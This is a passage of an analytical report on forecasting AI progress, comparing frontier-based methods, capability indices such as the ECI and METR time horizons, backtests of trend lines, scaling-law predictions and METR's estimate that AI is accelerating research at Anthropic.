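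Benchmark scores are harder to handle, because TFDEA's constant yearly growth would soon take them past 100%. One solution is to use the odds of a correct answer, score / (1 − score), instead, as Gundlach and colleagues do in their equation. If the odds triple every year, a score of 50% rises to 75%, then 90%, then 96%.

But averaging odds doesn't work for mixtures of models. The odds for A and B are 1 and 9, and their average, 5, corresponds to a score of 83%, but the user would get 70%. A forecaster could avoid this by building the frontier from ordinary scores and using odds only to calculate the rate of change. Another option is a measure without a maximum, such as METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete.

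Forecasting the price of a fixed score also avoids the ceiling, since a price can keep falling by the same factor. However, this works only for scores that some language model has already reached. With variable returns to scale, an input-oriented DEA model can't date a record score, and an output-oriented one can't date a record-low price. AI forecasters most want to predict such records, so they would often need the modified program in *Technology Forecasting Using DEA in the Presence of Infeasibility*.

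Adding more benchmarks would not necessarily make the frontier more informative. Zhang and colleagues found that three factors explained about 95% of the variation across their six benchmarks, and only one of the factors clearly increased with compute. If each benchmark is a separate output, a model can reach the frontier by doing unusually well on just one, perhaps because its training data contained the answers. Combining the benchmarks into one capability score would reduce this risk, but it would again require choosing weights.

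Contamination of this kind is hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues checked whether models released after the 2025 AIME contest did better on its problems than their MATH-500 scores would suggest. Among 90 models, the difference was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so they could not rule out a modest effect. Old benchmarks can also stop showing progress. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, all six boundaries had stopped rising by the third period, and on five of the six benchmarks more compute brought little or no improvement.

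Price is an awkward attribute because companies can change it at any time. Du notes that DeepSeek offered its reasoning model R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI was charging $15 for o1, and argues that the gap reflected market power more than cost. If OpenAI had then cut its price, the frontier might have moved without any new technology. TFDEA assigns each product one release date, so the forecaster would have to treat every price cut as a new product, as Gundlach and colleagues do. The cost of using a model also depends on how long the user lets it reason, so one model can appear at several points on the frontier.

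Finally, developers can do more than the public frontier shows, because they test models for months before releasing them and keep some for internal use. They also rarely publish the training compute of their leading models, which makes it hard to estimate a capability boundary for those models. A TFDEA forecast based on public data would predict when customers can buy a given combination of price and performance. That is enough for a buyer, but the predicted date could be too late for a government that wants to know when a developer first has a dangerous capability.

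## Backtests of trend lines on AI capability

Most published forecasts of AI capability extrapolate a trend. Tracking a trend over several years requires a scale that outlasts individual benchmarks. Two such scales in common use are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, and the time horizon, from METR, which evaluates AI models.

### Two scales for comparing models

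The ECI uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, which is its ECI score, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. For example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. Going from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope.

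Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a table of benchmark results. The table can have many gaps, since two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so a steady trend over time comes from the benchmark results and isn't built into the index.

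METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. METR estimates how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters take the logarithm before fitting a line. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched.

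Both scales are least reliable for the best models. Measuring a time horizon well requires enough tasks longer than the horizon itself, and long tasks are expensive to create. The ECI has a similar problem with hard benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues, who introduced the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), suspected that they had overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had done well on them yet.

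ECI scores can also change after a model's release, because every new result affects the whole calculation. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166. By November 2026 its score was 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That 3-point difference equals about 11 weeks of progress at the recent pace.

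### Lines through the best models

Epoch AI and METR normally fit their trends only to models that beat every earlier release. In Epoch AI's analysis of ECI data from September 2026, this leaves 23 of about 230 models. These trend lines are therefore frontier methods in their choice of data, like the 1995 line through record chess ratings. Unlike TFDEA, they use only one attribute, and they estimate the rate of change differently.

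Measuring models by a single attribute hides some differences between them. Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. When Lee compared them, GPT-6 Astra held the record in mathematics with 170, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164. A DEA frontier with both outputs would include both models, while a trend line through the overall index would include only Astra. The overall index also leaves out price.

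### Backtesting forecasts of benchmark scores

A forecaster can predict a model's score on a test by extrapolating that score directly, or by first extrapolating general capability and then converting it to a score. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches on 38 models and six benchmarks.

The direct methods fit an S-shaped curve to scores, with either release date or training compute as the input. The two-step methods first fit a straight line from date or compute to a measure of general capability, then fit an S-shaped curve from capability to the score. One measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. The other, called PC-1, was the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

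Pimpale and colleagues divided the models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for frontier models, in percentage points:

| Method | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
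| Directly to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Both two-step methods did better with release dates than with compute. This is convenient, since release dates are public and training compute often isn't.

Release date is a much weaker predictor for ordinary models than for frontier ones. In a separate test on all models, it was the worst of four predictors, with an error of 14.6 points, versus 6.8 for PC-1. A company can release a small, weak model at any time, so knowing the date doesn't help much unless the model is one of the best. This supports fitting trends to frontier models when forecasting the frontier.

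However, the test included few frontier models, and some of its forecasts were for only about two months ahead. None of the six methods was a simple baseline, such as assuming that the record would not change, which might have been hard to beat over two months. The results are therefore better evidence for choosing between the methods than for how accurate a forecast a year or more ahead would be.

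Pimpale and colleagues then used dates and Elo ratings to forecast the performance of AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps. They forecast that in January 2026 agents would solve 54% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified with a simple set-up, and 87% with the best public set-ups. The gap reflects the effort developers put into tools and prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, solved about 33% of the problems with the simple set-up and 62% with the best one.

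The choice of set-up also moved the forecast date for reaching 90%, from January 2028 with the simple set-up to March 2026 with the best ones. On RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, agents were forecast to match human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Most of the models behind these forecasts came before reasoning models, which Pimpale and colleagues warned might make progress faster than they expected.

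### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, examined whether progress had in fact sped up. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. For each, Epoch AI compared eight curves, where t is time and the other letters are constants to estimate:

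| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Constant for each type |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a break chosen by the software | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
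| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Epoch AI repeated the comparison with four ways of selecting the data. The first used only models that set a record on release. The second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The third took the best score available on each day, and the fourth did the same but drew straight lines between records instead of steps. With daily data, a period with many small releases doesn't count more than a quiet one.

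Epoch AI used an expanding window, much like the series of cut-off dates in Lim and Anderson's test of segmented rates. It added one observation at a time, forecast again, and scored the forecasts mainly by their error over the next six months. For the ECI, the first cut-off was June 2024, three months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The choice of data did not change the main conclusions. But on each measure, several accelerating curves did about as well as the two lines. The test therefore can't determine how fast progress will be in the long run, because two straight lines and a hyperbola can be close together for six months and very far apart after five years.

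WeirdML was the only one of the four measures for which a single line gave the best forecasts. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused on this kind of task in training. The other three measures mostly involve programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use them to train the model. Progress may not have sped up as much on other kinds of tasks. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a break in the trend.

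The reasoning split succeeded partly because of hindsight. In September 2024, a forecaster could not have known that reasoning models would need their own trend, and had too few of them to fit one. The three measures cover many of the same models and some of the same benchmarks, so they aren't three independent confirmations. The last five curves in the table could bend only upwards. The test was designed to detect acceleration and would have been poor at detecting a gradual slowdown.

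Epoch AI also seems to have introduced hindsight through the scores, by taking them from one recent version of the index, in which later results had helped to set the difficulty estimates for older benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues avoided this by recalculating PC-1 at each cut-off using only the data available at the time.

### How the choice of break changes the rate

Epoch AI has published two estimates of the acceleration in the ECI. In the earlier one, the frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The later one splits the models by type instead, and gives 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models.

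Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, but measured it in their own units. These can be converted to ECI points because both scales include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The conversion, about 24 points per unit, is approximate, since *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* uses GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort and Ho and colleagues list it at high effort. The last column of the table shows how long a gain of 20 points would take, which is the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5:

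| How the data are split | Points a year before | Points a year after | Years to gain 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 (Epoch AI) | 8 | 15 | 2.5 before, 1.3 after |
| Non-reasoning and reasoning models (Epoch AI) | 6 | 14 | 3.3 before, 1.4 after |
| April 2024 (Ho and colleagues, converted) | 8.4 | 16.4 | 2.4 before, 1.2 after |
| No split, from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 1.8 |

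The estimates of the recent rate are similar, so forecasters who accept the break will get similar dates whichever one they use. Those who draw one line through the whole period will expect the same gain to take about five months longer.

The earlier rates differ more, partly because the April 2024 analysis goes back to December 2021, when the scores are very uncertain. The two approaches also treat the arrival of reasoning models differently. With separate lines, part of the gain appears as a sudden jump. In September 2024 the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. If the lines have to meet at the break, a jump like this makes the later line steeper.

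Estimates of how much growth in time horizons accelerated show a similar spread. Epoch AI found that time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier METR estimate that the doubling time fell from seven months to four during 2024, which means growth became 75% faster.

### Forecasts compared with later results

Ho and colleagues fitted a line to record-setting models and found that capability had grown by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Writing in late 2025, they forecast a capability of about 4.4 units by October 2028. In ECI points, that is about 13 a year and a score of about 192. The next table compares the same line, converted to ECI points, with models released since then:

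| Model | Release date | Forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 | 153 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154 | 155 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 157 | 159 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 166 | 174 |

For about the first seven months, the forecast was off by no more than 3 points, which is about as much as Epoch AI's revisions can move a score. It then fell well short of Claude Fable 5.2's score. Even the growth rate at the top of the confidence interval would have given a forecast of only about 169.

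Epoch AI's steeper line, fitted to reasoning models up to June 2026, did only slightly better. For early November it gave 168, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2's score was at the very top of that range, and the central line would not have reached it until April 2027. Bogaart and colleagues noted that the result was above the trend but was "just one data point". OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined it at the top of the index.

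The comparison mixes two versions of the ECI because Epoch AI changed its statistical method in between. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that the change was meant to give better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average, which is too little to explain a gap of 6 points.

Anthropic's own version of the index gives an idea of how far public models lag behind internal ones. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on it. According to Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, the company reported in December that an internal model had scored 186.3. If a point means about the same on both versions, the internal model's 6.9-point lead equals roughly half a year of progress at the trend rate.

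Forecasting the ECI is also different from forecasting useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that top the index, met the organisation's standard for employees. To use an ECI forecast to predict when a model will meet that standard, a forecaster needs to know which ECI score corresponds to it, if any single score does.

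Converting the index to time horizons can introduce large errors too. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

which gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours. For October 2028 they forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Because capability is in the exponent, an error of 0.1 units changes the horizon by 45%. The forecast also applies the formula to tasks hundreds of times longer than those GPT-5 could complete, where nobody had yet been able to check it.

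### A rate-of-change method at the 2024 break

Ho and colleagues tested how well a trend line would have predicted AI progress when reasoning models arrived. They fitted the line to data up to September 2024, deliberately choosing the worst moment for the cutoff, and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the next year. Every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

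The same test works for the single-attribute version of TFDEA. The ECI rises by a fairly constant number of points instead of a constant percentage, so the natural choice is to average the points gained per year from each past record to the latest one. The table applies this to Epoch AI's scores, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023, and compares it with a regression on all the records and with a line from the first record to the latest. Each forecast is for one year ahead:

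| Date of forecast | Latest record | Rate-of-change method | Regression | First to latest record | Actual best a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 141 | 131 | 134 | 150 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 157 | 137 | 144 | 150 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 163 | 145 | 152 | 155 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 159 | 151 | 154 | 159 |
| Average error | | 6 | 12 | 8 | |

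Forecasts made just before the break were too low under all three methods, since nothing in the index pointed to reasoning models. The rate-of-change method came closest because it gave most of the weight to the last four months, when four new records were set after GPT-4 had held the record for almost a year. It estimated 9.5 points a year, compared with 2.3 for the regression. Starting the regression in December 2021 would have improved its forecast, but even a slope of 8 points a year gives only about 140.

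After the break, a single new model, o1-mini, doubled the rate-of-change method's estimate to 20 points a year, and the method's next two forecasts were 7 and 8 points too high. The regression adjusted too slowly and was still 7 points too low in the last row, more than six months after the first reasoning models.

These four forecasts concern one break and use scores calculated much later, so they don't show that the rate-of-change method is generally better. In a period with a burst of records but no lasting acceleration, the regression would probably have been more accurate. The line from the first to the latest record reacted more than the regression and less than the rate-of-change method, and its average error was between theirs.

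A forecaster could also have started a new line as soon as reasoning models appeared. In December 2024 there were only two records to fit. They gave a slope of 23 points a year, which would have made the forecast for December 2025 too high by 11 points. By the end of March 2025 there were three records, which gave a slope of 14.5 points a year, very close to the rate Epoch AI later estimated from 13 records. The new line forecast a best score of 160 for March 2026, and the actual best was 159. Three records are very little data, so some of this accuracy was luck.

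### How soon could a forecaster notice a break?

Ho and colleagues tested their acceleration detector on simulated data in which capabilities suddenly started to improve faster. The detector fits two joined lines to the frontier, chooses the break date that fits best, and flags an acceleration if the second line is steeper than the first by more than a set ratio. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months.

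Noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising noise from half the moderate level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long, while accelerations of four or eight times were not much quicker to detect than a doubling. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

But the detector also raised false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has accelerated, and the detector never misses a real acceleration, an alarm raises that probability only to about 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence.

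With the threshold set at a doubling, the detector would also have missed the real break, because it measured only a 1.95-fold increase in pace on the historical data. A lower threshold would have caught the break but produced more false alarms.

Forecasters face the same choice with Claude Fable 5.2. Adding it to Epoch AI's records since September 2024 raises the rate-of-change estimate from 14.7 to 20.5 points a year, but the regression slope only from 14.2 to 15.6. Both new figures exclude GPT-6 Astra, which would raise them further. For November 2027, the rate of change gives an ECI of about 194 and the regression about 185, a difference of roughly seven months of progress at the slower rate. The rate-of-change estimate was also about 20 in December 2024, and the resulting forecast was 8 points too high even though progress had accelerated.

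## Scaling-law predictions and direct measurements of the pace of AI research

The release dates and scores of past models gave no sign of the 2024 break. Scaling laws use information that trend lines leave out, mainly training compute, so they might reveal a change of pace earlier, or at least help explain one.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the training software rewards good answers. Scaling laws work best for predicting the loss at the end of pretraining, within a single training recipe. If a developer changes only the amount of compute, a few small runs are enough to estimate the loss of a much larger one. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" and notes that it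 can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the ECI and o3 scored 149. That gap is about a year and a half of progress at the index's recent pace, and even a perfect forecast of o3's loss would not have predicted it.

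### Benchmark scores across developers

Benchmark scores are harder to predict from compute, because developers use different data and methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much these differences matter. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most came from the leaderboard that Zhang and colleagues used for their capability boundary. They estimated each model's training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, and then fitted this equation:

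ln(score / (1 − score)) = b₀ + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to it, which would raise a score from 50% to 69%. The period effect covers technical progress that all developers share, the developer effect covers a company's own methods (its "secret sauce"), and the model effect covers the rest.

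An effect of size δ is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(δ/0.79). Shared progress added 0.69 between the first and last of the study's three periods, equivalent to 7.5 times as much compute. This implies that efficiency doubled about every seven months, close to the eight months that *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated for 2012 to 2023.

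The equation explains only 53% of the variation between models. Much of the rest is variation between models from the same company. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile uses its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th percentile, after allowing for who made each model and when. With the same compute, if the less efficient model scored 50%, the more efficient one would score 78%. A company's compute budget and past efficiency are therefore not enough to predict its next model's score closely.

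Mertens and colleagues also broke down the progress of the best models. Meta's Llama 2 70B led the first period with 30.2%, and GPT-4.5 led the last with 84.6%, using nearly 5,000 times as much compute. The last column of the table repeats their calculation with the coefficients they estimated separately for 61 large models from major developers:

| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds, all 809 models | Change in log-odds, 61 large models |
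|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | +1.7 |
| Shared technical progress | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Developer-specific methods | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Model effect | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| Total (with rounding) | +2.5 | +2.5 |

In the main estimate, compute accounts for more than the entire gain, because GPT-4.5 scored lower than the equation predicts from its compute and developer. Adding the first three contributions to Llama 2's score gives about 95%, roughly ten points too high, even though Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation to data that included GPT-4.5.

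With the coefficients for large models, compute accounts for only two thirds of the gain, and shared progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 50 instead of 7.5. These figures have wide margins of error because they are based on 61 models, but large models are the ones that matter for forecasting the frontier.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the study relies on an outside estimate. If the true figure is a tenth of that, the contribution of compute in the main estimate drops from 2.9 to 2.1. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without any models from that source, and compute was still the main driver at the frontier.

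Further down the range, efficiency mattered much more. Among major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold. Methods shared by all and methods specific to one developer contributed about equally to that fall.

The study left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because their training compute does not include the compute they use while answering. With these models included, frontier progress appeared less dependent on compute, although compute remained the largest factor. Mertens and colleagues warn that frontier progress could slow significantly if compute grows more slowly. That follows if efficiency keeps improving at its old pace, but recent figures from OpenAI suggest that this pace can change abruptly.

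### OpenAI's loss record

Developers rarely publish the loss of their leading models, but OpenAI's chief scientist did so in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that developers should use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. The paper reports the log-perplexity, or average loss per token, of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.7 is about as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens each time.

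*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes METR's analysis, which fits two joined lines to the record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and the Swedish news site Techkoll gives METR's range as four to ten (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

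A standard scaling law suggests the opposite. With steady growth in compute and efficiency, the yearly drops in loss get smaller. In the earlier example, where avoidable loss falls by 27% a year, the first three drops are 0.27, 0.20 and 0.14.

The size of the break also shows how much the inputs would have to change. Under the scaling law,

yearly fall in loss = a × (loss − E) × ln(g × h)

where g is the yearly growth factor of compute and h that of algorithmic efficiency. The constants a and E are fixed, and loss − E can only shrink as models improve. For loss to fall seven times as fast, ln(g × h) must therefore be at least seven times as large. If compute and efficiency together had been growing twofold a year, they would now have to grow about 140-fold. If they had been growing eightfold, they would now have to grow more than two-million-fold, which is absurd. Either OpenAI's pretraining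 had been improving very slowly before 2026, or the company has changed its recipe so much that the old constants no longer apply.

There is some evidence that pretraining had stalled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and started falling again with GPT-5.3. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a user of the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute within a few months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. If gw is right, much of the steep fall in loss is catching up, and extrapolating from it would overestimate future progress.

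Part of the pattern could also be a measurement artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it wouldn't explain a fall that began two years later. Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artefact but notes that the test sample is small, as OpenAI acknowledges.

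### How a correct scaling law can give a wrong date

A scaling law can be accurate for every model trained with the old recipe and still give a wrong forecast, because developers change the recipe. In the earlier example, where compute grows fourfold a year, the developer reaches the target loss in 2.2 years if efficiency keeps doubling every year. It takes 1.3 years if new methods make efficiency grow eightfold a year, and 3.3 years if research on efficiency stalls. A forecaster who had the right constants and predicted compute perfectly could still miss the date by about a year.

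Forecasters also have to convert a predicted loss into abilities. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) writes that Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. At the new pace, OpenAI's models would cross that range in about seven weeks. Davidmanheim adds that the range would not suit Anthropic, whose models divide text into more tokens per word and so have a lower loss per token.

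Loss and capability have also improved fastest at different times. The ECI accelerated when reasoning models arrived, while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. In 2026, loss began to fall steeply, but according to Techkoll, METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index. Megan Kinniment and two colleagues at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for instance to reason at length, and that this skill can improve benchmark scores even when loss barely changes. This is a hypothesis from a research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

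Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026. The two companies use different test data, so forecasters can compare changes in slope but not levels of loss.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Compute, loss and benchmark scores are indirect signs of how fast AI research is moving. METR tried to measure the pace more directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

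METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval leaves out uncertainty about how to analyse the data. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

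METR also guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. At that share, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. They think other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

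Outsiders can check only part of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. But much of that material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the uncertainty. Lorica adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Research also involves choosing problems and interpreting ambiguous results, which may not have sped up as much.

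The public data also fit other explanations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the results of released models alone could reflect a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Internal models' scores make that harder to believe. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data well.

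The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different account in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it scaled up reinforcement learning, but Anthropic's did not roughly double until late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have made the same gain later, with little help from AI.

This account and METR's lead to different forecasts. A one-time gain from reinforcement learning should produce a new straight trend line, but if AI is speeding up research, the line should keep getting steeper as the models improve. One year of data is not enough to show which is happening.

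The uncertainty already affects decisions. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by then.

### When AI speeds up its own development

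If better models make research faster, the rate of change depends on the level already reached, and none of the three methods normally accounts for this. The table shows how much forecasts can diverge as a result. Every row except the first starts at twice the old pace, and one unit is the amount of progress that used to take a year.

| Assumption | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
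| The old pace returns | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Today's pace continues | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| The pace doubles with every 4 units of progress | 2.5 | 6.8 | Infinite |
| The same, but never more than 3 times the old pace | 2.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 |

Regression over several years would fall between the first two rows, since most of its data come from before the speed-up. TFDEA gives recent growth more weight, so it would get closer to today's pace, but would then hold that pace constant and fall behind again. Both methods also depend on released products. If the gap between internal and public models changes, the public frontier can speed up or slow down for reasons unrelated to research.

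A curve with a rising rate avoids the lag but can be far too high within a few years. The curve in the third row becomes infinite after 2.9 years, like the hyperbola in Epoch AI's test, but after one year it is indistinguishable from the capped version. Fit to past data isn't enough to choose between them, so the choice requires some idea of what might limit research.

In a scaling-law forecast, the natural place for the feedback is the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Instead of a constant h, the forecaster could write

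ln h = S × ln h₀

where h₀ is the yearly growth that human researchers would achieve alone, and S is how many times faster research goes with AI. S rises as models improve, and a higher S makes them improve faster. But each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. If every doubling of efficiency makes the next one take 1.5 times as much research, the pace keeps rising only if each doubling also raises research output by more than 1.5 times. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, discuss a model of whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

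The extra term makes the forecast more realistic, but its values are hard to estimate. Even the deliberately simple model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Kwa, 2026) needed eight parameters. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, instead extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. Todd wrote nine months after Kwa and had newer evidence, but a difference of about five years is still very large for a planner.

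Expert judgement hasn't been a reliable substitute. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### The case for bottlenecks

Research consists of many steps, and speeding up some of them leaves the others as the limit. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, the overall speed-up is

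1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, research goes 3.6 times as fast overall. Even if that 80% took no time, the speed-up could not exceed five times. That limit rises only when AI takes over more of the remaining steps.

Some of those steps depend on hardware. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and if compute contributed as much to past progress as Mertens and colleagues estimate, researchers with the same number of chips may gain less than they hope from working faster. Large training runs also take time, typically three to four months by the outside estimates that gw cites. AI can ease both limits by designing more efficient experiments, but it can't remove them.

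Gains in coding output have also been much larger than gains in overall productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa (2026) argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents make individual researchers a little over twice as productive.

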